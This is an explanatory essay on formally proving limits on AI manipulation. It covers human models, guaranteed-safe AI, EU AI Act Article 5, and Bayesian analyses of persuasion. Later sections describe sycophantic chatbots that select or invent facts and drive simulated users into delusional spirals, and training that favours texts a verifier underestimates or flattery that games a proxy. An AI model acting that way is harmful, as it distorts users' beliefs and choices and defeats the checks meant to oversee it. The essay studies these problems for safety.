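# Human models and the verification of limits on AI manipulation

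## What a verifier must prove when a rule concerns effects on people

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers use it where failures are dangerous, for example to show that a robot avoids collisions, that a controller keeps a machine within a safe region, or that the software in a medical device behaves as intended. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases someone tried, a proof covers every case that its mathematics describes. The method is especially hard to extend to AI systems when the requirement is a ban on manipulation, meaning influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. That reasoning is not part of the system, so the proof also needs an account of how the person reasons.

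For a car's automatic brakes, the system is the braking controller, and the specification is the formal requirement that the car never touch the vehicle ahead. A model of the surroundings gives the car's mass, the grip of the road and the hardest braking that the vehicle ahead can manage. The verifier is the procedure that proves the controller meets the specification in every situation the model allows. On an icy road with less grip than the model assumes, the car may still crash even though the proof contains no mistake, because the proof doesn't cover that road.

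*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes this dependence in its definition of a guaranteed-safe system, which requires a specification, a verifier and a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings). Where a full proof is out of reach, a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation also qualifies. Uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee by an amount that can be calculated. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\eta$ at each step, a property proven over $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\eta)^n$. With $\eta$ at 1%, this bound is about 0.61 for a conversation of 50 exchanges. For a model of human reactions, any value given for $\eta$ is itself an empirical claim.

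A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that can break the specification inside the model. A model is sound if it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more; such a model is called a sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for replacing a detailed description of the world with a coarser one. Whenever the world moves from one state to the next, the coarse model must allow the move between the coarse versions of those states. A braking model is sound in this sense if it lets the vehicle ahead stop harder than any real vehicle can. The controller then has to keep a longer gap than it needs, but the certificate holds on the road.

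Nondeterminism means leaving open which of a set of behaviours will occur, without giving them probabilities. For example, a model may allow a pedestrian at the kerb to step out or stay put, and the proof has to cover both. If a probabilistic model gave stepping out a one-in-a-million chance, a verifier could accept the collision as a small risk, but it cannot do so without that probability.

### Rules on outputs and rules on effects

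Suppose a savings provider runs an AI assistant that helps people choose between two funds, A and B. One possible rule is that the assistant's text contains no false statements. A verifier can check this with the text and a list of facts about the funds and their customers, without knowing anything about the reader or how the text affects them. This rule is an output-level specification, meaning a formal requirement on the outputs alone.

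Another possible rule is that the assistant's text must not distort the user's choice. This is an effect-based specification, a formal requirement on how outputs affect people. The same sentence may have no effect on one reader and determine another's choice, so a verifier cannot tell from the text alone whether the assistant has kept the rule.

A message can break either rule without breaking the other. "Most people your age who joined this year chose fund A" may be true and still sway people who would have done better to compare fees. A misprint in the year fund A was founded is false but probably sways nobody.

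Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model, a verifier can check how outputs relate to inputs, but not how outcomes relate to inputs. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends in complicated ways on many facts about the world, so a robust formal version of the rule needs a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box, which is also an unsolved problem.

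The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, includes rules that concern effects on people. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or deliberately manipulative techniques and have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The distortion must work "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", must lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Point (b), in the Official Journal text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", and also requires the objective or effect of material distortion and actual or likely significant harm. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines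 on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* require all the conditions in point (a) to be met, with a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm, though a likely effect is enough. They also cite EU case law under which accurate information can mislead through its presentation, so proving that every sentence is true would not be enough to show compliance. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) reserves authoritative interpretation for the EU's Court of Justice. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish the harm in a manipulative process from the harm in its outcome, and read Article 5 as resting mainly on outcomes. The wording of both points is still current,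 since the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left it unchanged. The amendment added two bans, on systems that generate intimate imagery without consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans concern the system's output and, apart from the question of consent, can be applied without a theory of the viewer. About a year after the older bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action, so there is little practice to draw on.

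### Notation

To turn a rule on effects into something provable, one has to describe the person, the system and the comparison in symbols. A person starts in state $h_0$. The system produces an output, the person moves to a new state, and this repeats for $T$ exchanges, after which the person is in state $h_T$. Let $b_T$ be the state they would have reached without the influence in question. The requirement is then

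$$\Pr_{\pi,K}\left[\,D(h_T, b_T) > \varepsilon\,\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every user in the class } C.$$

The verifier must prove that, for every user in a stated class, the probability that the system moves them further than $\varepsilon$ from the baseline is at most $\delta$. Someone must first define the class of users, the baseline and how distance from it is measured, and choose values for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

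- $h$, the human state, holds the beliefs, preferences and other facts about a person that decide how they respond next. Which facts go in? If the state records only a reader's opinion of the two funds, it has no room for their trust in the assistant, and a proof built on it cannot register a text that builds trust this week and draws on it next month.
- $o$ is a single output. It may be the wording alone, or also the order of the options, the timing of a reminder and the voice that reads it aloud. Whatever falls outside $o$ falls outside the guarantee.
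- $\pi$, the system's policy, gives the probability of each output, given the conversation so far. A retrained model or a new set of standing instructions is a different $\pi$, so the certificate has to state which versions it covers.
- $K(h' \mid h, o)$, the human model, gives the probability that a person in state $h$ who receives output $o$ ends up in state $h'$. It is the part of the world model that concerns people. It may be one rule or, with nondeterminism, a whole set of rules, all of which the proof must cover.
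- $D$ measures the distance from the baseline. It can track a belief, a preference or the chance of a choice, and it can count movement in every direction or in one only.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest shift the rule tolerates. The AI Act has the word "appreciably" in this place.
- $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding $\varepsilon$. The unit matters here. A $\delta$ of 0.001 per conversation permits an average of 1,000 violations in a million conversations. Nor does it limit their size: once a shift is past $\varepsilon$, a slight excess and a complete reversal count the same.
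- $C$ is the class of users: all adults, all customers of the provider, or all people whose starting state lies within certain limits. If it depends on hidden facts, such as a user's state of mind, somebody also has to find out who belongs to it.

The baseline $b_T$ needs careful definition, because the same assistant can be well inside the limit on one comparison and far outside it on another. The baseline might be the state of someone who read nothing, someone who read an even-handed page, or someone who talked to a human adviser. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read static information cards instead of talking to a language model, but the cards also favoured one option. The comparison therefore usefully measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information, but it does not measure the total distance from a balanced presentation.

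A baseline is also counterfactual, because a user cannot make the same choice both with and without having read the assistant's text. For any one user, the verifier must estimate at least one of the two outcomes from a model or from other people's behaviour.

### The savings-fund example

Suppose the baseline for the savings assistant is a neutral information page about the two funds, and a user who reads it has a 0.50 chance of picking fund A. The assistant may not raise this chance by more than 0.05. Then $D$ is the increase in the chance of picking A, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the chance may be at most 0.55.

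The assistant now writes its sentence about what most people of the user's age chose. Under one human model, $K_1$, the user takes the sentence as weak evidence about the quality of the funds and picks A with probability 0.53. Another model, $K_2$, gives more weight to people's wish to do as others do, which raises the probability to 0.58. The shift is therefore 0.03 under $K_1$, so the text passes, but 0.08 under $K_2$, so it fails. The text, the rule and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, and a verifier could produce a flawless proof of either verdict, depending on which model it used.

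If the verifier used $K_1$ but the user behaves as $K_2$ predicts, the assistant breaks the rule despite holding a valid certificate. If nobody knows which model is right, the verifier can treat the pair nondeterministically, which requires the text to pass under both. The text then fails. This approach is cautious, but if $K_1$ is right, the provider loses a harmless sentence. If the verifier adds enough further models, including some in which any mention of fund A brings the chance to 0.70, hardly any useful text passes and the guarantee becomes vacuous.

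A trial would be enough to verify a single text. With the baseline known to be 0.50, roughly 800 readers are enough to tell 0.53 from 0.58 by the usual statistical standards (a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). But the assistant writes a new text for each user, in reply to what that user has just typed, and no trial can cover texts that do not exist yet. The verifier therefore needs $K$ to extrapolate from texts that have been tested on people to new ones.

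$\delta$ has not affected the result so far, because one fixed text and one model give one definite shift. It matters once the assistant varies what it writes. Suppose it uses the disputed sentence in one conversation out of 50 and leaves the chance at 0.50 in the others. The probability of exceeding the limit is then 0.02 under $K_2$, so the assistant meets the requirement if $\delta$ is 0.05 but not if it is 0.01.

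### Three questions inside one requirement

The difference between 0.53 and 0.58 comes from different assumptions about how people change. Which assumption is right is a factual question, at least in principle, and it belongs to $K$. Psychology, economics and machine learning all have candidate models of how people change.

Even if everyone agreed on 0.58, they could still disagree about which changes the rule should forbid. Suppose fund A has lower fees, which the neutral page mentions in small print and the assistant explains clearly. A rise from 0.50 to 0.58 might then be the result of good advice. The rule in the example would still forbid it, because it limits the chance of a choice regardless of whether honest argument or manipulation changed that chance. The rule also doesn't restrict pushing people towards fund B. Whether such cases are forbidden depends on $D$, the baseline and $\varepsilon$,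 and data about readers can't determine how to choose them.

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no formal specification can fully capture harm, because the true standard of harm lies outside any specification and always contains more information. The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that an external standard must contain information the specification lacks. That is very nearly the conclusion, so the argument is better read as a warning than as a theorem. It also leaves room for narrow rules. A provider can stipulate a limit such as "no more than 0.05 above the neutral page" without claiming to have captured everything that matters about influence.

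The guarantee must also specify which users it covers. An average rise of 0.03 can mean that every user moved by 0.03, or that one user in ten moved by 0.30 and the others not at all. In the second case, a guarantee for every user is false even though the average is small. The European Commission starts from the "average" individual within the targeted group, but allows authorities to look at specific individuals where personalised manipulation or effects on vulnerable groups make the average hard to use. Its guidelines draw on consumer law, where the average-consumer test is expressly not statistical, so no authority has to show that some percentage of people succumbed. A court can apply such a standard, but a verifier needs $C$ and $\delta$ to be specified first.

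## How guaranteed-safe AI proposals treat people

A verifier needs a human model $K$ to check the savings assistant, and someone has to build that model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss at length how to build world models, but most of what they propose about modelling people is in one paragraph and a footnote.

In their architecture, the AI system's output reaches the world only if the verifier can establish that the specification holds relative to the world model. This applies regardless of how the developers built the system or whether anyone can interpret it. Verification can happen before release or while the system runs. In the second case, each of the savings assistant's draft replies would wait while the verifier determined what $K$ allows the reply to do to the reader.

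The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For a rule against manipulation, that includes every effect a conversation might have on a reader's beliefs for as long as the rule applies.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from level 0 to level 5, by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column applies their scale to the savings assistant.

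| Level | World model | For the savings assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the implementation | The developer trains on past conversations and hopes that new users resemble old ones |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts which fund a reader will pick, without giving reasons |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models of their own | A learned system proposes accounts of how readers choose, and testers check that it gives enough weight to published psychological theories |
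| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Psychologists have examined every assumption about how a sentence changes a choice |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A proof connects the reader's choice to the physics of the brain |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | The rule must hold however readers react, for example "every fee quoted matches the price list" |

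The ranking assumes success, so it is little help in choosing which level to attempt. Level 4 is far from achievable for a reader's choice of fund. Level 5 is achievable, but only for rules on outputs. A limit on how much readers change their minds can't hold in every possible world, because for any sentence, there is a possible world in which it changes everyone's mind.

Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues think handwritten models may not be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users, in which case the models have to be built with machine learning. In one method they describe, a language model writes probabilistic programs, which describe how events depend on one another and on chance. Experts can read and audit these programs, but the programs' predictions may be poor. Another method infers a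 probability distribution over theories from data. It is meant to correct a common fault of learned models, which can assign high confidence to wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. An assistant that writes a new text for every reader constantly creates such situations.

### Modelling people as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a world model will often have to include human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that experts can audit and one that predicts well.

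To keep the model interpretable, they propose nondeterminism, with a set $\mathcal{K}$ of possible human models in place of a single one.

Such a set can be easy to read even when the people it describes are hard to predict. For example, "a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 13 metres per second" is one line long, and it holds for everyone because no sprinter has run faster than that. The verifier can use it without a theory of where pedestrians want to go.

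There is no known limit on how fast a person's opinions can change. The sentence "the company behind fund A went bankrupt this morning" can reduce a reader's chance of choosing A from 0.50 to almost zero, and that change is appropriate if the sentence is true. A sound $\mathcal{K}$ must therefore allow very large changes from very short texts. It must also distinguish the texts that can cause such changes from those that can't, or the verifier will block harmless texts too.

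Developers can combine models of different levels in one system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that models of sensors might reach level 5, while developers will have to use weaker models for social phenomena. This works well for a car, where the specification concerns the distance between bodies and most of the proof depends on mechanics. But when the specification concerns what happens in a reader's mind, nearly the whole proof depends on the weaker models.

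Their eight worked examples also rarely model people. Only the world model for the autonomous vehicle explicitly includes human preferences and objectives. The world model for translating computer code includes what an attacker can and cannot do, which is in effect a nondeterministic model of a person. The medical diagnosis agent gives advice and recommends treatments, but its world model covers only the human body and environmental factors. A proof based on that model might show that a drug suits the disease, but not that the agent avoided frightening the patient into taking it.

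### Human models inside the specification

The chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a detailed world model because the consequences of advice depend on many facts. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm. This difficulty would remain even if the verifier could foresee every consequence.

One response is to use a proxy that is easier to define and measure. The savings provider might replace "the assistant must not distort the choice" with "fewer than 1% of users may report feeling pressured". In ordinary use, an assistant that meets the second requirement may also meet the first. But training the assistant to keep those reports down may favour flattery, which leaves users feeling unpressured while they choose fund A anyway. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being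 a good one once it becomes a target. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system optimises strongly.

Another response is to learn the specification from people. Most kinds of data cannot determine someone's preferences, even in unlimited quantity, and many learning methods are highly sensitive to their assumptions about where the data came from. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person and the AI as players who share a goal that only the person knows. A verifier could then require the AI to be provably beneficial to the person. The verifier may again need assumptions about how the person's behaviour relates to their preferences, which would make the specification depend on a human model. If the assistant has already influenced the user, the user's choices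 are poor evidence of what they would otherwise have wanted.

### How accurate the model would have to be

The bound $(1-\eta)^n$ gave 0.61 for a conversation of 50 exchanges when the model was wrong at most 1% of the time. Suppose a much better human model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 per step, and the user has 1,000 exchanges with the assistant:

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

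A user who has 20 exchanges a week reaches that number in just under a year. The proof establishes only that the assistant has at least a 0.37 probability of keeping the rule throughout those exchanges. The assistant may manipulate fewer than 63% of such users, since it may keep the rule even where the model is wrong.

For the figure to reach 0.99 over the same 1,000 exchanges, $\eta$ would have to be about 0.00001. To claim an error rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need to observe around 300,000 independent reactions with no errors. It's also unclear what they should count as an error. If $K$ gives a user a 0.53 chance of picking A and the user picks B, that doesn't show that $K$ is wrong, because a single reaction can refute a model only if the model rules that reaction out.

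Multiplying the factors also assumes that the chance of an error stays below $\eta$ at every step, given that the human model has been right so far. Training can break this assumption. If the provider rewards sales, training will favour texts whose effect the human model underestimates, because those texts pass the verifier and still sell. An error rate measured on last year's texts may then be far too low for this year's. Errors may also cluster in the same people, since a human model that is wrong about a user once will probably be wrong about them again.

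Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if the world model appears to be inaccurate. The guarantee is relative to that model and the monitor checks the model, so critics seem mistaken when they object that anyone who really had a guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. Monitoring people raises a different problem, because a monitor can record clicks and replies but has to infer beliefs from them, and it may do so too late. A car's backup controller can brake before a collision, but if the savings assistant's backup is the neutral page, the reader sees it only after reading the text that changed their mind.

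Another suggestion is to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewal. With $\eta$ at 0.001, a period of 50 exchanges has a bound of about 0.95. Over twenty consecutive periods, the bound still falls to 0.37, unless the provider uses the breaks to find and correct the model's mistakes.

### Can people be predictable enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out plans complicated enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

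That last argument is weaker for manipulation than it looks. A system that regularly talks people into things would show that their reactions are partly predictable. But a manipulator needs only one message that works on one reader, and can try another if it fails, while a verifier has to bound the effect of every message the system might send. The manipulator's knowledge of people may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret, so it couldn't be used in an auditable proof.

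Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have since narrowed its proposed scope to systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology, and that people therefore shouldn't talk to directly. Such a system might design a controller for an electricity grid, and the verifier would check the design before anyone used it. These supporters don't recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. They also exclude problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless the differences between people average out.

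An electricity grid operator can predict demand by averaging over households, without knowing anything about any particular one. If each of a million households has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, about 10,000 kettles will be on, usually give or take 200. This assumes that households act independently, which they won't if they all take advice from the same assistant.

On this narrower view, the main protection against manipulation is to keep the AI from conversing with people. That is a reasonable policy for a dangerous system that produces useful designs, but it doesn't help the savings provider, whose product is a conversation with the AI.

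Sceptics doubt that anyone can build a sound overapproximation of human psychology that still lets useful outputs through. One suggested starting point is to assume that no message shorter than some number of bits can subvert a person. Nobody knows the number, and it would probably differ between a minute's exposure and a year's. Sceptics also point to how little of the physical world existing proofs cover. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally checked the design of its landing computer, but no proof covered the landing itself. For a chatbot that must not spread misinformation, it is also unclear whose minds the model of human psychology should cover, since a user may post the chatbot's answer online or use it in a speech.

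None of this proves that a useful sound model of a reader is impossible. But the supporters who exclude chatbots do not claim that such a model is available, so on chatbots the two sides are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. They disagree mostly about how much valuable work remains once conversation is excluded.

### Weighing human models by probability

A verifier that treats human models nondeterministically gives the same weight to a far-fetched model as to a well-supported one. Scientist AI, a design that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025, uses probabilities instead. As Worden (2026) describes it in *AI and World Models*, the system doesn't act on the world. It forms theories from evidence and gives each a probability, which it can use to estimate the risk of an action that another AI system proposes. A developer could then use the estimate as a guardrail, blocking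 actions that are too risky. Given data $E$, the probability of a human model $K$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(K \mid E) \propto P(E \mid K)\,P(K).$$

Suppose that, given the evidence, $K_1$ has probability 0.7 and $K_2$ has probability 0.3. The disputed sentence raises the chance of choosing A from 0.5 to 0.53 under $K_1$ and to 0.58 under $K_2$. The average is 0.545, so the expected shift of 0.045 is within the limit of 0.05. But there is a 0.3 probability that $K_2$ is right and the sentence breaks the limit. A guardrail that limits only the expected shift passes the sentence, while one that allows at most a 0.05 probability of a violation blocks it. If later evidence lowers the probability of $K_2$ to 0.03, both pass it. A nondeterministic verifier would keep blocking the sentence until someone removed $K_2$ from the set.

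This flexibility helps only if the right model is among the candidates. If readers behave according to a model $K_3$ that the system does not include, the probabilities of $K_1$ and $K_2$ still add up to one, and the risk estimate can be precise but wrong.

Worden notes that Bengio's proposal doesn't explicitly define the scope of its world model. He believes the model should cover human social and mental life. He argues that any guardrail with a veto over harmful outputs needs this scope, because many of the outputs' consequences occur among people. Most current work on world models focuses on physical objects.

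Worden says this would be hard. Physicists can say fairly precisely where a theory such as Newton's mechanics applies, and the theory explains many observations from a few assumptions. Within its domain, it usually also gives predictions with estimated errors. Theories of social life generally have none of these advantages, so he expects a world model to give broad ranges of outcomes for people, and a guardrail based on it to block more. The savings provider may therefore lose harmless sentences again, even if the guardrail uses probabilities instead of worst cases.

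A model of the reader also has to include what the reader thinks of the assistant. Worden stresses that people readily attribute beliefs and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation. A user who thinks the assistant cares about them may give its sentence about other savers more weight than the same sentence on a printed page. This is another reason for the human state $h$ to include more than the user's opinion of the funds. Worden concedes that people are themselves unreliable judges of what others think of them, and that a system will often have little evidence about a particular user.

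Worden also insists that developers build the world model from conventional software, because he thinks nobody can form a tractable theory of a large neural network. In principle, this goes too far. Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing algorithms that verify properties of neural networks, although these are much harder to apply to large language models. And if a vast number of connections were enough to rule out a tractable theory, the same argument would rule out a theory of the human brain, which Worden's guardrail needs at least in outline. More practically, he suggests starting with a narrow domain, blocking whatever the model doesn't cover, and widening the domain slowly.

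### Leaving people unmodelled on purpose

Dalrymple's plan, Safeguarded AI, deliberately keeps its model of people vague. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes to specify the absence of catastrophe instead of everything people value, and to give AI systems limited tasks such as supplying clean water. An AI system's plan scores lower the further it would take the world from the status quo, meaning what would happen if no powerful AI system acted.

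Dalrymple recognises that this penalty can reward interference. Suppose the forecast is that half of a town's savers will choose fund A, but an exact human model predicts that 54% will. A plan that includes a well-aimed message could bring the share back to 50%, and it would score better because it manipulated people.

His remedy is to leave human decisions highly uncertain, without assigning probabilities to the possibilities, and to judge each plan by its worst case. Suppose that, without a message, the share choosing A could end up anywhere from 40% to 60%, at most 10 points from the forecast. With a message, people might comply or rebel, so the share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, at most 20 points from the forecast. Sending nothing is then the better plan. But if the model's builders don't allow for a strong enough backlash, sending the message may again be rated better.

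A commenter under the post asks how Dalrymple would define divergence from the status quo, and how a system could avoid interfering with people while still achieving its goals. Even a new water supply changes where people live and what they do. Someone suggests in reply that propaganda may be unnecessary if AI systems already run most of the economy, but admits that this doesn't answer the question directly.

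The same commenter raises AI-powered "memetic warfare", in which persuasive messages leave everyone effectively insane, and doubts that anyone could specify this catastrophe without first specifying human values. The answer is that the AI system may submit only a proof that its plan satisfies the specification, and such a proof contains no argument about what people ought to value. People settle questions of value earlier, when they write the specification, with help only from AI systems no smarter than humans.

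The same reply acknowledges that this answer leaves a danger in the human model itself. Someone could replace the deliberately vague account of people with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The system would still submit only proofs, but its plans would probably use persuasion once deployed. A human model accurate enough to verify the savings assistant's texts could also be used to search for the texts that influence readers most.

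## Bayesian models of how people update beliefs

Bayes' rule describes how confidence in a claim should change when new evidence arrives. As a human model, it assumes that people's confidence really does change this way. In its odds form, the rule needs only one multiplication:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{q_1(o)}{q_0(o)} \times \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $c$ is the user's credence in the claim (their degree of belief, from 0 to 1) before reading the output $o$, and $c'$ is their credence afterward. The user thinks $o$ would appear with probability $q_1(o)$ if the claim were true and $q_0(o)$ if it were false. The likelihood ratio, $q_1(o)/q_0(o)$, measures how strongly the output supports the claim.

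Suppose the user starts with a credence of 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1, that fund A will do better than fund B. If they think the sentence about other savers is 1.13 times as likely to appear when A is the better fund, their odds rise to 1.13 to 1 and their credence to 0.53. If we use this credence as the probability that they choose A, we get the human model $K_1$, in which the user treats the sentence as weak evidence.

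Bayes' rule suits verification because an auditor can read every assumption in it. Likelihood ratios also multiply, so a model of single messages can be extended to a whole conversation, provided each ratio accounts for the earlier messages. The rule can also be used to prove theorems that cover texts the assistant hasn't written yet.

### A limit on belief in false claims

Suppose the claim is false and the user models the source correctly. This means that $q_0$ matches the probabilities with which the system really produces its outputs when the claim is false. Let $L_t$ be the product of the likelihood ratios after $t$ outputs, starting from $L_0 = 1$. The average factor by which the next output multiplies it is

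$$\sum_o q_0(o)\,\frac{q_1(o)}{q_0(o)} = \sum_o q_1(o) = 1.$$

Grunwald (2025) uses the same short derivation for statistical tests. However long the conversation lasts, the average of $L_t$ stays at 1. Now suppose the system ends each conversation as soon as $L_t$ reaches some value $k$. The average at the end still can't exceed 1, and every conversation that got to $k$ contributes at least $k$ to it. At most a fraction $1/k$ of conversations can therefore get there:

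$$\Pr\left[L_t \ge k \text{ for some } t\right] \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

This result, Ville's inequality, holds even if a system keeps talking until it succeeds by chance. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2011) explain in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* that taking the largest value reached so far exaggerates the evidence, but only to a limited degree.

To move a user from 1% to 99% credence, the system has to raise the odds from 1/99 to 99, which takes a likelihood ratio of 9,801. If the claim is false, the chance of this ever happening is at most about 1 in 9,800. The user doesn't need to know how the system behaves when the claim is true, since the derivation works for any $q_1$.

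The bound is much weaker for small shifts. Moving from 0.50 to 0.55 takes a ratio of only 1.22, so the chance may be as high as 0.82. A system can reach this figure by recommending fund A whenever A is better and in 82% of the cases where it isn't. A user who knows this policy and sees a recommendation will raise their belief that A is better to exactly 0.55. The bound also applies to each claim separately, so if a user discusses 100 false claims and starts at 50% on each, the bound allows an average of about one to reach 99%.

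*Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) gives a related result for a receiver who understands the sender's strategy. The receiver's new belief, averaged over all the messages that might arrive, equals the old one. If they expected the message to make them more confident, they should already be more confident now. A sender can therefore change such a person's belief with a particular message but can't raise it on average.

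### When the system selects the evidence

Both results assume that the user knows how the system chooses what to tell them. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and validate their opinions, can make that assumption false.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian model to study how sycophancy can lead a rational user into delusional spiralling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. The paper cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, and reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. One user, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

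In the model, the user is unsure about a single yes-or-no question. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to their credence. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim voices it 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately receives two facts. Each points to the right answer with probability 3/5 and to the wrong one with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whichever report most raises the user's confidence in the opinion they just voiced, whether or not it is true.
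4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The bot replies sycophantically with probability $s$ and impartially otherwise. It validates true opinions as readily as false ones and has no aim of spreading falsehoods. In a delusional spiral, the user's credence in the false answer rises over time. Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic if that credence reaches 99% within the conversation. They started users at 50% credence and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $s$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

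They then tested two remedies. One prevents the bot from inventing facts, so it can only choose among true ones. The other warns the user that the bot may be sycophantic, and the user then estimates how often it is, along with the answer to the question.

| | Bot may invent facts | Bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| User takes every reply as impartial | Catastrophic spirals become more common as $s$ rises, reaching 50% of conversations at $s = 1$; significantly above the impartial bot's rate from $s = 0.1$ | Fewer spirals, but still more as $s$ rises; significantly above the impartial bot's rate from $s = 0.1$ |
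| User knows the bot may be sycophantic | Far fewer spirals; significantly above the impartial bot's rate from $s = 0.1$ to $0.5$, with a decline from $0.6$ | Far fewer spirals than for unwarned users; significantly above the impartial bot's rate from $s = 0.2$ |

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents facts at random, to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of plain error. This bot caused spirals too, but the sycophantic bot caused significantly more among unwarned users at every rate above zero. Random errors don't depend on the user's opinion, so they don't feed back into it.

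In the model, a fact that supports the false answer multiplies its odds by 1.5, and a fact against it multiplies them by 2/3. With an impartial bot, the average factor is $0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6 \times 2/3 = 1$, as the derivation requires. To become more than 99% confident in the false answer, the user must hear 12 more facts for it than against it. The chance of that ever happening is $(2/3)^{12}$, or just under 0.8%, which is within the bound of 1 in 99. But when the user voices the false answer to a sycophantic bot that can invent facts, the factor is 1.5 every time, so the bound fails.

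### Why true statements and warnings are not enough

A bot that reports only true facts can still choose which of two facts to report. If the user voices the false answer, the bot can support it unless both facts point the other way, so it succeeds 64% of the time. Its reply then multiplies the user's odds on the false answer by 1.2 on average. Once the user's credence in the false answer passes about 71%, such a bot, if it always replies sycophantically, pushes them further towards that answer on average.

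Chandra and colleagues gave the bot two facts per round for convenience, but a real chatbot usually has many more to choose from. With ten, at least one would support the false answer 99.4% of the time, so forbidding the bot to invent facts would make almost no difference. The simulation therefore probably overstates the benefit of requiring the savings assistant to write only true sentences.

Warned users have to infer the sycophancy rate from the bot's replies. This can be hard when the bot is moderately sycophantic, because a run of agreement may look like a run of honest facts. A very sycophantic bot is easier to detect because its replies follow whatever the user has just typed. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts is harder to detect than inventing facts, which would explain why the truthful bot misled warned users more often than the inventing bot did.

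However, the remaining effect is small. The chart for warned users goes up to only 0.015, compared with 0.6 for unwarned users, according to PPC Land's *always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users mit model finds*. Ville's inequality explains why. The warned user knows how the bot chooses its replies and is unsure only about $s$. Averaged over the rates they consider possible, the chance of a catastrophic spiral can't exceed 1 in 99, although it may be higher at a particular rate. The paper's dramatic figures come from users who calculate perfectly but are wrong about their source. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

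Real people may also respond to a warning differently from the warned user in the model, who treats constant agreement as a reason for suspicion. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which people rated a source as more reliable when it made claims they expected. Two of the best-known victims of spirals came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but continued anyway.

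### Replications and experiments

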